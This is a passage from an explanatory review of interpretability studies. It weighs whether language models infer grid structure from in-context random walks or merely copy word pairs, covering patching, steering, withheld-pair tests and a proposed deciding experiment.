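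Their energy measure doesn't support them either. On their scale, lower values mean more structure, but the measure rose from 0.785 in short texts to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 words. Unstructured activations would score about 1.07, and one full round of neighbour mixing on a ring would give 0.40, so both values suggest some structure. The rise is smaller than the reported spread and doesn't rule out either explanation. It also doesn't fit their statement that the geometry and the behaviour "move together".

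### Patching and steering

Kowalyshyn and colleagues then intervened on the activations, using 200 pairs of texts that ended with the same word. Each pair had one text from each layout. They replaced the activation at the last word of one text with the activation from the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the word's neighbours in the other layout. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch.

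| Layer patched | Preference transferred | Score for unseen neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

The patching shows that the last word's activation affects the prediction rather than merely recording the layout. But by layer 30 the model has almost finished computing its answer, so replacing the activation largely replaces the answer, however the model reached it.

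The results in the last column rule out copying from the text that received the patch, but not from the text that supplied the activation. They concern neighbours whose links never appeared in the receiving text, and a positive score means the patched model favoured them. However, those links could have appeared in the supplying text. A grid walk of 1,400 words crosses each link about 58 times, so induction heads had many chances to copy the pair there, and the patch could then have carried it over.

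To steer the model, the researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 texts of each kind. Adding five times this difference to the model's activations on new ring texts recovered 0.449 of the contrast between ring and grid predictions. A random direction of the same size recovered 0.019, and a direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect (−0.006). These controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

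The steering direction might represent a grid, or it might only label the type of walk and change which copied pairs the model is more likely to produce. Neighbours whose links were missing from the text were much harder to promote. This counts against the idea that the direction activates a complete grid, because a complete grid should have included them.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inferred structure operate together. This is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for copying. Arditi's experiments show that Llama relies heavily on copying heads, while the results of all the interventions on Llama can be explained without an inferred grid. The evidence for inference would be better if the model correctly predicted a word pair that was missing from every text it could have copied from.

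### Pairs missing from the whole text

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on another model, Gemma-2-27B. Each of 16 grid positions had four words, and each visit to a position produced one of them at random. The researchers prevented certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions from appearing consecutively, though other words from the same positions did. The model still favoured neighbours on the withheld transitions, but less strongly than on those it had seen.

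This rules out copying exact word pairs as the whole explanation for Gemma. It doesn't rule out a looser kind of copying, because the four words at each position had similar meanings. If "rain" had preceded "bread", a head that treated "snow" like "rain" could predict "bread" after "snow" without inferring the grid. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations.

Another approach is to set a task that copying can't solve. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave open models a walk, followed by examples of a rule such as "two steps down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time, but they may have made little use of the grid. The prompt gave six of the eight possible examples, so ruling out the words already used leaves three candidates,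 and guessing among them gives 33%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so those models could often learn the rule itself.

Lepori and colleagues call the grid representations "largely inert". Their result is evidence that models can't readily use any such grid for new tasks, but a grid might still help them predict the next word of a walk.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models did better on a two-step task after seeing demonstrations of it solved on other walks with different word placements. Probes could read the grid equally well with or without the demonstrations, but erasing the grid directions did more damage, relative to erasing random ones, when the demonstrations were present. This means that the models use the grid at least sometimes,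 and that they can use a readable grid more in one prompt than in another. The researchers acknowledge that shortcuts such as eliminating candidates also contribute to the improvement.

### An experiment that could decide

The most useful next experiment would repeat the withheld-pair test on Llama with four unrelated words at each position. In the original grid, each link would normally appear dozens of times, so a model that had inferred the layout could reasonably treat a withheld link as nonexistent. With four words per position, there are 768 possible ordered pairs, and each appears fewer than three times on average in 2,048 words. A particular pair would be absent about 7% of the time by chance, so its absence is weak evidence about the layout.

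The researchers would then remove either the induction heads or the directions that encode grid position, using controls that distinguish the words equally well. They should leave the previous-token heads alone, since both explanations need them. The remaining explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Withheld pairs at first | Without induction heads | Without position directions |
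|---|---|---|---|
| Copying exact pairs | Not predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Copying and an inferred grid in parallel | Predicted | Still predicted | Lost, but seen pairs mostly survive |
| Copying between words that share an inferred position | Predicted | Lost, along with most seen pairs | Lost, but seen pairs mostly survive |
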